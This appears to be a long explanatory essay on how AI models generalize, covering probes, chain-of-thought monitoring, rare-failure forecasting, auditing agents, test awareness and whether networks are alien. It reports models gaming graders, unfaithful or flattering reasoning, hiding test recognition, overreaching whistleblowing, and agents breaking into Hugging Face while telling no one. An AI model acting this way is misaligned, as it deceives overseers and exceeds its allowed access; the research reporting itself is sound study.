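Li and Webb then counted how often the model switched to the answer for the other pattern. It did so in 98% of trials if any token could appear in either role during training, but almost never if every token always had the same role. Both kinds of model did almost perfectly on ordinary test prompts. When they reversed the tokens' roles, models trained with fixed roles and a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed. The intervention had therefore revealed a difference between the models that did not show up on ordinary test prompts.

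It wasn't a perfect guide, however. Models with larger vocabularies passed the reversed test even after training with fixed roles. Li and Webb measured the switching rate when a model first reached 95% accuracy, so some models may have developed the mechanism later.

A simplified description of a network can match it closely on familiar data and still mispredict its behaviour on new inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) tested this with transformers trained to complete code or to process strings of balanced brackets. It simplified the networks' internal representations, for example by keeping only a few dimensions, and compared the results with the originals. The simplified versions consistently matched the originals less well on new kinds of input. They sometimes failed where the original generalized correctly, and sometimes did better than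 the original. In the second case, anyone relying on the simplified version would have trusted the network too much.

One likely reason is that a simplification keeps the dimensions that vary most on familiar inputs. It drops those that hardly vary, but an unusual input may change them a great deal.

Superposition creates a similar problem for maps of a whole model. Ameisen and colleagues found strong connections between features that are never active together on ordinary text. To remove these from a general map, they multiply the weight V between features i and j by a measure of how often both are active:

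V · E[aᵢ aⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where E is an average over ordinary text. If the two features never occur together, the result is zero however large V is. This makes sense for describing normal behaviour, but an unfamiliar input could activate both features, and the connection would then matter. A graph for that particular prompt might show it, but only after someone had thought of the prompt.

Even a graph for a single prompt can fail to explain the model's response if the prompt is strange enough. When Ameisen's group gave Claude a harmful request with scrambled letters and capitals, it refused. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was unexplained error, so the group couldn't trace what led to the refusal.

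### Probes under distribution shift

Probes, simple formulas that read one piece of information from a model's activations, need much less computation than these tools, but they can learn shortcuts. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes on 29 datasets to recognize the intent behind a text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.998 on new examples from the training datasets. When the researchers held out one dataset at a time, the best average was 0.918, and accuracy varied greatly between datasets. The probes had apparently learned a mixture of intent and superficial features of the datasets.

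Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes also perform poorly on very long inputs and multi-turn conversations, which are common in practice.

When a probe scores lower on new data, the activations may still contain the information it was trained to detect. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one kind of data did badly on another, but new probes trained on the second kind could still do well. The activations still contained the information but encoded it differently. This is little help to someone who needs a warning about a new situation but has no labelled examples from it to train a new probe.

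A probe may also score lower on new data because the inputs contain less information about the quantity it predicts. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a probe explained 64% of the variation in a statistical quantity on familiar data and 40% on unfamiliar data. The paper points out that either the model's representation had become worse or the new inputs said less about the quantity. It isn't possible to tell which from the scores alone, although the model's own predictions also became much worse.

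Some probes remain useful when the data changes. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied cases where a model mixes up which fact in its prompt belongs to which person or thing. In all six models tested, a probe trained once was a better guide to these errors than the model's own confidence, whether the vocabulary, the irrelevant text or the amount of competing information changed. With two such changes combined, it remained better in five of the six. These shifts were all fairly limited.

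*Position* (2026), a paper on the science of AI, argues that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as a scientific hypothesis that should predict when the network will generalize and when it will fail. The account of modular addition does well by that standard. Researchers haven't yet tested most explanations of large models this way.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Some models write out their reasoning before answering, which may make it easier to see what they are doing. The written steps, called a *chain of thought*, affect the answer because the model takes them as input as it continues. But the model also computes a great deal between one token and the next, and none of that has to appear in the text.

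Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning with attribution graphs of its internal computations. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it had used the square root of 64, as it wrote. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, though it may not have captured one.

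In another version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4, dividing by 5, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, its working changed to match. A reader would have seen a normal calculation that happened to agree with the user.

A model's reasoning can also leave things out without stating anything false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a test. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Nobody can directly check what the model represented, but the signs generally became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. The method can also miss signs of recognition. In one test, the model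 mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

OpenAI has nevertheless relied heavily on written reasoning to study how its models behave outside their training distribution. Its approach is to reward models for good results without rewarding or penalizing what they write in their reasoning. Training then gives them no direct incentive to hide a bad plan. In September 2026, however, Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing", for three reasons:

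- Models increasingly mix reasoning with using tools and communicating with people or other AI systems. Developers have to supervise much of that communication, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better pretraining lets models solve harder problems without writing anything down.

The last reason would apply even to a model that never tried to hide anything, since nobody can read reasoning that the model doesn't need to write down. Pachocki thinks these problems may be solvable, and suggests combining written reasoning with monitors that have access to a network's activations. Such monitors could reveal computations that the text omits, but they would have to work on inputs unlike those used to train them, and many probes have lost accuracy on such inputs.

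## How do researchers search for unexpected behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers have to find an input that produces an odd response before they can explain it. They have developed better search methods than trying prompts at random, and ways to estimate how much their searches have missed.

### Why ordinary tests miss rare behaviour

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 makes a model behave badly. If p is that share, the chance that a test of m randomly chosen prompts contains none of them is

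(1 − p)^m

If a model shows a behaviour on one in 100,000 prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. But if people then send the model ten million prompts of the same kind, about 100 will trigger the behaviour.

A model that passes every test prompt can still fail many times in use. After 10,000 prompts with no failures, a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000 is still just about plausible, and that would mean 3,000 failures in ten million uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day.

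A model's responses are also partly random, so a prompt that gets a good answer once may get a bad one on the thousandth try. And the calculation assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. If people use a model in ways the testers didn't think of, more test prompts of the old kind won't help.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

One precaution is to have a program flag unfamiliar inputs as they arrive, so that a person can check them. The simplest detector uses a classifier's own confidence. For each input x it computes

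s(x) = max over classes c of p(c | x)

and flags x if s(x) is below a chosen threshold. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this in 2016, and more complicated methods often do no better. It works only as far as unfamiliar inputs make a network less confident, as they usually did in the experiments by Kang and colleagues.

Other detectors use activations. Write e(x) for the activations near the end of the network, μ_c for their average over the training examples of class c, and Σ for a table of how they vary within classes. The detector then measures the distance to the nearest class:

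d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The Σ⁻¹ gives a deviation more weight in directions where the training examples hardly vary. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) lists many other scores. One measures how badly a second network, trained to compress and rebuild normal images, rebuilds the new image. This score can also be high for a normal image, since a one-pixel shift is enough to raise it.

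Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither confidence nor distance measures whether an input is out of distribution. Confidence measures how sure the network is about which known label to choose. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an airplane a dog if the airplane has the features that separate dogs from cats. A familiar photograph of two objects may get low confidence because two labels fit. Across 14 image models, confidence-based detectors that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

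Distance-based detectors fail when the network never learned the features that distinguish the new inputs from the training data. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks produced nearly the same activations for dogs as for cats. A distance-based detector scored 0.537 at picking out the dogs, hardly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

An obvious remedy is to add a "none of these" class and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples. The network then rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

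Modelling how probable each input is under the training distribution and flagging the improbable ones doesn't give the best detector either. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers scattered around 0 and unfamiliar ones are scattered around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Given one number of each kind, choosing the one that is less probable under the familiar distribution picks the unfamiliar number 86% of the time. Choosing the larger number is right 92% of the time, but you can only use this rule if you already know where the unfamiliar inputs will be.

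Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs wouldn't be enough to predict whether a model will be wrong. A network may classify a scan from a new hospital correctly, and a model finetuned on insecure code may give a harmful answer to a familiar prompt, such as someone saying they are bored. Detecting unfamiliar inputs can also conflict with handling them well. A network that copes well with noisy photographs should classify them as confidently as clean ones, so its confidence can't be used to detect the noise. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be unsure about a collection of unusual images, it became better at detecting most new kinds of object, but its accuracy on altered images of familiar objects fell by more than 10%.

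### Searching for inputs that trigger a behaviour

Researchers can also deliberately search for strange inputs. With an image network, they can increase the probability of a chosen class or the strength of an internal feature by adjusting the pixels step by step, as they do to make adversarial examples and metamers.

Text is harder to optimize because a token can't be moved slightly towards another token. A program can instead try many changes to a prompt and keep those that make the chosen behaviour more likely.

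In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) at Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, searched six open models for surprising responses to single prompts. One of their methods used access to the model's internals to gradually change prompts to bring out a chosen behaviour. Another generated and tested a huge number of prompts. A second language model then judged each response using a list of yes-or-no questions.

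The researchers found more than 1,300 patterns of odd behaviour. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked a question in English about an overcrowded lifeboat. A model called Inkling made a sexual advance to someone who had asked how to clean grout, and a Qwen model encouraged a seriously ill user to end his life. When the researchers repeated the prompts, some behaviours appeared in only 1% of responses and others consistently. They don't yet have good explanations for the Russian answer or for Qwen's response.

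The main weakness of automatic search is that it finds whatever the judge scores highly, even when the judge is wrong. An early version of the rules for self-harm counted putting ice on the skin as harmful advice. The researchers had people label the transcripts the search found, and revised the rules until the judge agreed with their labels. The problem also affects language models trained to write prompts that elicit a particular behaviour, like those in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025).

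Jones and colleagues also note that a search for optimized inputs can find a failure too rare ever to occur in practice, or miss a common one because it covered the wrong kind of prompt. Transluce has tried to connect its searches to how often a behaviour occurs. According to a description on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, it trained agents to write realistic prompts and used them to calculate a lower bound on the behaviour's frequency. This bound can show that a behaviour is common enough to worry about, but not that it is rare.

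Attackers can use similar searches to find prompts that defeat a model's safety training, so developers try to find and fix those weaknesses first.

### AI agents that question other models

Some behaviour appears only after a long conversation, or when a model has tools and documents to work with. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a program that tests models in such situations by using two other models, an *auditor* and a *judge*:

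1. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences. For example, the model being tested might work for a company and find evidence of wrongdoing among its files.
2. The auditor invents the details, including the documents and the results of any tools, and talks to the model over many turns. It can go back to an earlier point and try a different approach.
3. The judge scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deceiving the user.
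4. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revise the scenario.

Anthropic first used Petri on 14 models with 111 scenarios. Some models told to act independently tried to report their company for wrongdoing even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models were partly responding to the structure of the story. If so, they resemble the image classifiers that recognized cows by the grass, because in most stories where an employee discovers a secret file, the file reveals something bad.

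Petri depends heavily on the researcher's ideas, because the auditor is better at filling in a scenario than at inventing one. Auditors sometimes ask leading questions or create unconvincing tools, and there is slight evidence that some judges score models from their own developer more favourably. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often a behaviour occurs in normal use.

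To find out how much an auditor misses, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. An earlier agent, from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. The table shows how it did with some of the tools.

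| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a tool that steered the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and another AI that wrote many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Extra tools sometimes made the agent worse, and sparse autoencoders gave it little benefit. It underused some tools, had trouble telling useful evidence from noise, and sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. The Petri summaries helped with some behaviours. The agent recognized models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 without them.

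Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. The tool helped much less on models trained on examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all if those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. Accidental behaviour in a commercial model may be easier or harder to find than either kind, so these percentages don't measure how much a real audit would miss. A stronger model than Haiku 4.5 would probably also investigate better.

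### Comparing a model before and after training

Much unexpected behaviour comes from finetuning, so it makes sense to compare a model with its earlier version. The simplest way is to give both versions the same prompts and look for differences, but this misses rare behaviour for the same reason as any small test. Researchers can get around this by exaggerating the difference. Write z_before and z_after for the logits that the two versions give the possible next tokens. Text is then generated from

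z_after + k · (z_after − z_before)

where k sets the amount of exaggeration. Suppose finetuning raised the probability of starting a harmful reply from 0.01% to 0.1%. With k = 2, the probability becomes about 9%, so the behaviour will probably appear within a few dozen attempts instead of a thousand.

Comparing a model's activations before and after finetuning can also show what changed. Researchers used this method to find that training on insecure code had strengthened the "toxic persona" feature in OpenAI's models. Sheshadri and colleagues cite 2025 work by Minder and others, who used simple interpretability methods to recover what some models had been finetuned on. Those models had learned from artificial documents, which may leave unusually clear traces.

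Comparing two versions of a model can't reveal anything they share. For example, comparing a pretrained model with its finetuned version won't reveal a problem with a glitch token that both have from pretraining. Long training on varied data also changes many things, most of them intentionally, so researchers still have to work out which changes matter.

### Forecasting failures from a smaller test

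Some failures are too rare to appear in a test at all, but a test can still provide evidence about them. Jones and colleagues use the fact that a prompt which hasn't yet produced a bad response still has some probability of producing one. They call this its *elicitation probability*, p. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate p for every prompt in a test, either by sampling many responses or by calculating the probability of a particular bad response.
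2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share S of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit the straight line log S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to predict the riskiest prompt among n.

The line comes from the statistics of extreme values, such as the highest flood in a century. Along it, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 1 in 100 million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The number of zeros halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 1 in 100 for 10,000 prompts and 1 in 10 for 100,000. A large deployment may therefore include a prompt that often triggers the behaviour, even though every prompt in the test looked safe.

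Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information. They used 900 prompts to forecast the probability of a dangerous response to the riskiest of 90,000 prompts, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, they did so 72% of the time. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, which matters because underestimates create false confidence.

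Because it relies on only ten scores, the forecast can change a lot from one test set to another. It also assumes that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which isn't true if people find new uses for a model or attackers adapt to it. And the researchers checked forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, while real deployments are far larger than that.

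Another method approaches a rare failure in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that make a model write far too much or repeat itself endlessly. They generate random prompts, keep the ones with the worst responses, and make small random changes to those. They keep only the changed prompts that are still at least as bad as the cutoff, then raise the cutoff and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, and after three stages a fifth of the prompts reach the target, the estimated probability is

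0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002

or 1 in 5,000. The method needed as few as 200 responses and found severe cases in all 12 models that the researchers tested. However, the prompts are strings of tokens chosen by a mathematical formula and hardly resemble what people write. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn that their estimates are for comparing models under fixed conditions, not for predicting how often a failure will occur in use. They contrast their method with OpenAI's *deployment simulation*, which uses realistic conversations but becomes imprecise when failures are rare.

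### When models notice the test

Most of these methods rely on a model behaving in a test as it would in normal use. But a test is often an unusual input itself. For example, it may involve an invented company, an incriminating email that is easy to find, and work that nobody needs done. Models increasingly identify such scenarios as tests.

Some models write in their reasoning that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to a third of its runs on some tests in 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models can also recognize a test without mentioning it, as the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations suggested.

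To measure recognition more directly, Li and colleagues asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test (413 did) or from real use (333 did). The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These scores are probably close to the most the models can recognize, because a model asked about tests may notice signs it would otherwise ignore.

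Part of the score may reflect writing style. All the judging models rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and which model was in the conversation explained about 11% of the variation in their judgements of real transcripts. A model can therefore seem better or worse at recognizing tests depending on which model's conversations it judges.

Probes have found the same distinction inside models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with scores above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the signal grew steadily with model size across 15 models. But probes can learn superficial features of a dataset, so some may be detecting how test questions are worded rather than anything the model uses.

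Still, recognizing a test can affect a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which changing the activations linked to this recognition also changed the models' safety-related behaviour. A model may be more careful when it recognizes a test, which makes it look safer than it is. It may also be less careful because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. This is a problem when the model is mistaken, as when Claude Mythos 5 kept treating real computer systems as simulated.

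Developers have responded by making tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a program that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. Researchers also rewrote many of the scenarios. These changes reduced how often Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47.3%. But some models missed the opportunities to misbehave once these were less obvious, so a lower rate of surprising actions didn't necessarily mean better behaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how much the changes reduced how often models recognise a test without saying so.

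The next version, Petri 3.0, has an add-on that runs tests with the same instructions and software a model would have in real use. Anthropic has handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to keep it independent of any AI developer.

Researchers can also take a real conversation, delete the model's last response, and have the model being tested write a new one. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages this way, traces of the original model still influenced whether the conversation looked real.

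Researchers can't remove some signs of a test because they are part of what it measures. To see how a model responds to a crime or a plan to replace it, researchers have to put it in that situation. If the model has rarely encountered such situations, their rarity is good evidence of a test.

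## Are trained networks alien intelligences?

People who see networks behave unexpectedly often call them alien. They may mean that a network has a different origin from a human mind, computes differently, behaves differently on unfamiliar inputs, or has different values. Writers often move from one of these claims to another without noticing, which causes some of the disagreement about the word.

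### From wavy lines to a masked monster

David Berreby's Nautilus article *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (2015) is an early example of comparing neural networks to aliens. It describes patterns that Jeff Clune and colleagues designed to fool an image classifier. The classifier was at least 99.6% confident that one pattern, made of wavy lines, was a starfish. A phone app with a different network also identified the lines as a starfish, even when they were photographed from another angle and in different light. Berreby thought such answers sounded like an extraterrestrial's.

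Berreby concluded only that people shouldn't assume networks think as they do. People also see things that aren't there, such as a face in a piece of toast, but others understand the mistake because they have the same visual system. Networks don't share that system. Berreby didn't claim that the networks had strange goals. One of the other examples doesn't even seem alien. An essay-grading program gave a perfect score to nonsense written in long words and neat sentences, and a hurried human examiner might have done the same.

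The best-known picture of a language model as an alien is a drawing that a Twitter user called Tetraspace posted in December 2022. It shows two shoggoths, shapeless monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories that were slaves and turned on their makers. One has many arms and eyes and represents GPT-3. The other is the same monster wearing a small smiley-face mask, and represents GPT-3 after training on human ratings. Tetraspace later told *The New York Times* that the monster stood for something that thinks in a way people don't understand. Lovecraft's monsters are dangerous because they are indifferent to people, and Tetraspace expected powerful future AI to be dangerous for the same reason.

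The drawing of a tentacled monster is also about values, since it suggests that a chatbot's friendliness is superficial. Emergent misalignment, in which a narrow flaw in the training data can bring out harmful answers on other subjects, seems to fit this view. But the persona selection model explains such answers better, because a human villain might also give them. Advice to hire a hitman is one example.

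The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski used the comparison differently in 2023, to express surprise at how human the models seemed. In a passage quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, he wrote that it was as if a space alien had appeared that could communicate "in an eerily human way".

### Yudkowsky and Soares on strange preferences

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems much more capable than people would probably have alien preferences, and that this would be fatal. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

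1. Engineers grow an AI by adjusting billions of numbers, so nobody chooses its preferences or can read them off.
2. Training rewards behaviour, and many different preferences would lead to the same behaviour in training.
3. A much more capable AI would have options that never came up in training, and its preferences would lead it to choose things that people don't want.
4. More resources and less human interference would help it satisfy almost any preference, so it would be dangerous even if it had nothing against people.

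Their main comparison is with evolution. Evolution favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which gave people a taste for sweetness. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides practically no energy. Someone who knew only what evolution had favoured would have been unlikely to predict that.

The agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun support the second step on a small scale. The comparison with evolution is more controversial. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects that evolution could shape only genes, which set up a brain that then learns for itself, while developers train a network's behaviour directly. Developers can also test a model and retrain it before releasing it.

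The sucralose example also shows only that people can satisfy a preference without getting the benefit it evolved for. They still like sweetness, as their ancestors did. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that even a small difference between an AI's preferences and the intended ones is bad enough if the AI is sufficiently powerful. Much depends on how close the preferences have to be, and on whether developers could correct a small difference in time. An AI with almost human preferences could still be dangerous, so their conclusion doesn't strictly require AIs to be alien.

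### What Pachocki infers

In the September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki uses the word "alien" only in the title and once near the end. Pachocki argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, so we can't assume that it follows human principles by default or generalizes from them as a person would.

Pachocki's claim is about what people are entitled to assume. People trust a new colleague to act sensibly in an emergency partly because they have long experience of how other people behave. That experience doesn't transfer to a network. Pachocki claims only that people lose this reason to expect human-like behaviour, which isn't the same as having a reason to expect inhuman behaviour.

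Pachocki is most concerned about what the essay calls *value alignment*, which means holding to general principles and acting reasonably when goals conflict or a situation is unfamiliar or hostile. It differs from *goal alignment*, which means trying to accomplish a given goal. A model can follow instructions well and still apply its principles badly in a new situation. Pachocki sees no satisfactory theory of generalization and doubts that people will soon develop one without help from more powerful AI, so checking how models generalize is arguably even more important than the methods for training them.

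Training is very different from evolution and childhood, but the training text came largely from human minds. One of the essay's two approaches to alignment relies on this by trying to draw out the well-behaved part of what a model learned from that text. Pachocki worries that this approach can fail because enough training on very hard tasks can teach a model to bend its good-sounding thoughts to fit its goal. People often do the same, so this failure isn't especially alien.

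Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers who believe that evolution gave human minds something basic that training on text can't recreate. They expect language models to fall short of human intelligence. Pachocki also starts from the different origins of models and human minds, but expects models to surpass people in more and more areas while remaining hard to predict. The difference in origin isn't enough to tell which of them is right.

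*Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte*, an Italian commentary from Key4biz, argues that Pachocki's title isn't neutral. In its view, Pachocki makes a company's strategy look like a law of nature, which draws attention away from who decided to speed up and who bears the consequences. This is a reasonable point about rhetoric, especially since OpenAI is among the leaders of the race it warns about. But Pachocki also writes that no lab can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and the company's motives don't affect how its networks generalize.

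### Separating the four claims

The table shows what kind of evidence would help to settle each claim.

| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Different origin | Training by gradient descent instead of evolution and childhood | Training data that human minds produced |
| Different computation | A mechanism that people don't use for the same task | Matching steps in networks and brains, with matching effects when researchers disturb them |
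| Different behaviour on unfamiliar inputs | Different answers from people and networks on inputs new to both | The same answers, including the same mistakes |
| Different values | Consistent choices that people would reject, by a model that understands the situation | Good choices under pressure, in new situations and when nobody seems to be watching |

Systems with different origins can work in similar ways. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes separately, and the early layers of image networks respond to edges, as parts of the visual cortex do, although nobody programmed them to. However, networks trained on the same modular addition task have learned different methods, so a shared origin doesn't guarantee similar computation.

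Different computations can produce identical behaviour. For example, a person who multiplies on paper and a calculator that works in binary get the same answer for any pair of numbers. Similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence of similar computation, which was one of the objections to Centaur, the model finetuned on psychology experiments. Zimmer (2025) reported in *The New York Times* that Centaur's creators believe such systems can help them understand the human mind. But several cognitive scientists told O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, that Centaur doesn't accurately mimic human cognitive processes. Centaur also doesn't fully match human behaviour, as the reworded moral scenarios showed.

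Odd behaviour on unfamiliar inputs doesn't show that a network has odd values. A colour-blind person may sort fruit strangely without having unusual aims. Similarly, we can't infer what ChatGPT would do with power from its failure to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". Two chess players can also judge a position the same way while wanting opposite results, so a network could match our beliefs and reasoning perfectly without sharing our values.

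Suppose someone is certain that networks have a different origin, and thinks each claim makes the next one 80% likely. The probability that all three of the other claims are true is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

A person can therefore find every step plausible and still be unsure about the last one. A network could also have bad values without being alien in any other way, so this isn't an estimate of the danger.

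The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may be an example of networks reproducing human social behaviour. Contrepoints, a French magazine, retells it from an opinion piece by Cameron Berg, founder of the non-profit Reciprocal Research. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a shared file system and used it as a discussion forum. One discovered how to pass every task by cheating. The agents then convinced themselves that a human grader would punish cheats, and began to call those that had cheated "contaminated". Berg thinks this false belief created a group of outcasts who felt they had nothing left to lose. 700 agents eventually broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about the grading. Many wrote that this was unethical, but none told a person. Rumour, stigma and silence are common in human groups, and the agents may have learned these patterns from human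 writing.

### Are the comparisons fair to networks?

Some philosophers think people exaggerate the difference between networks and human minds because they have too flattering a picture of themselves. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) calls this bias *anthropofabulation* and considers four common criticisms of networks: they need too much data, adversarial examples fool them, nobody can interpret them, and they exploit the reward instead of solving the problem.

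People learn from more examples than they realize, which weakens the criticism that neural networks need far more data than people do. The criticism sounds convincing when we compare numbers of games. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from more than 160,000 recorded human games and then played over 100 million against versions of itself, while Lee can't have played more than 50,000. But a child who plays with a toy for a minute sees it from hundreds of angles, and we would usually count that as one example.

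Buckner argues that the other criticisms also apply to people. People can't see how they reach their own decisions, and they are notorious for gaming rewards. A network's answer to an adversarial example may even be correct in some sense, which fits Ilyas and colleagues' finding that some of the faint patterns correlate with the labels.

However, Buckner explicitly leaves out language and the complaint that what networks learn doesn't transfer to radically different tasks and inputs. So although the argument shows that critics often compare networks with an idealized person, it wasn't meant to show that networks handle unfamiliar inputs as real people do.

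Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two further mistakes. *Auxiliary oversight* means overlooking a side issue that keeps a model from showing an ability it has. *Mechanistic chauvinism* means refusing to count an ability as genuine because the model's method differs from a human one. They accept that networks may compute very differently from people, but object to treating that difference as a defect.

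*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of language models that have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". The models receive the word as a few tokens, not as letters, so the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make systematic mistakes without lacking the ability in question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although the story is about Noah. Early or small language models often gave the same answer.

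Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that neither a model's origin nor its failures on new inputs can settle whether it has mental states. They think people can reasonably attribute beliefs and desires to models in some cases, but should be much more careful about consciousness. People could also make the mistake with models that scientists made with animals. According to Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are*, scientists were so afraid of treating animals like people that they long denied complex thought in species that turned out to have it, including crows and octopuses.

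These arguments matter for judging what a network is capable of, but they help less in deciding whether to rely on one. If a model misreads a medicine label because of how the text is tokenized, the mistake is just as dangerous for the patient even if the model's reasoning was sound.

### How much does human data change?

Pope's other reply is that people also differ in their inductive biases, and this doesn't set them all fundamentally against each other. Even split-brain patients, who have had surgery that largely disconnects the two halves of their brain, don't acquire alien values. Pope also argues that training on human data gives networks human-like inductive biases, at least to some extent.

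Engineers often train a small network on a large network's outputs, which gives the small one many of the large one's abilities. Some people see training on human writing as the same process, with human brains in place of the large network. On this view, a language model is far less alien than a real extraterrestrial would be.

The main objection is that a network can learn from the same data as people without using the same internal process. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program and favour the shorter ones that fit the data. It would predict human writing extremely well, but its method would be nothing like a person's. Real networks don't work this way either, so the example shows only that shared data isn't enough to establish that a network works like a person. Establishing that also requires looking inside the network or testing it.

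Suppose we raised alien children on Earth, with human television and the internet. Would they be more or less alien than a language model? People who think data matters most would expect the children to grow up much like us. Those who think the learner matters most would expect them to stay strange, and language models to be stranger still, because training a transformer is even less like a human childhood than the aliens' upbringing would be.

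Experiments partly support both the view that trained networks are alien and the view that they are humanlike. Claude's emotion vectors, its internal representations of emotion concepts, have a structure that matches human ratings of emotions, which it must have learned from human writing. In subliminal learning, a model trained on lists of numbers generated by a model that prefers owls can acquire the same preference, but this depends heavily on its starting weights. A person reading the same lists would learn nothing about that preference. Training on human data seems to give networks many human concepts without removing every difference in how they learn.

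### A technology or a brain?

In 2025 Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* that it is a mistake to think of large models mainly as intelligent agents, human or alien. They see the models as cultural and social technologies, like writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, asking what a language model wants is like asking what a library wants. Farrell and Shalizi had argued in *The Economist* in 2023 that the shoggoth, a fictional monster used as a metaphor for language models, resembles markets and bureaucracies, which are older but also vast, impersonal systems that nobody fully understands.

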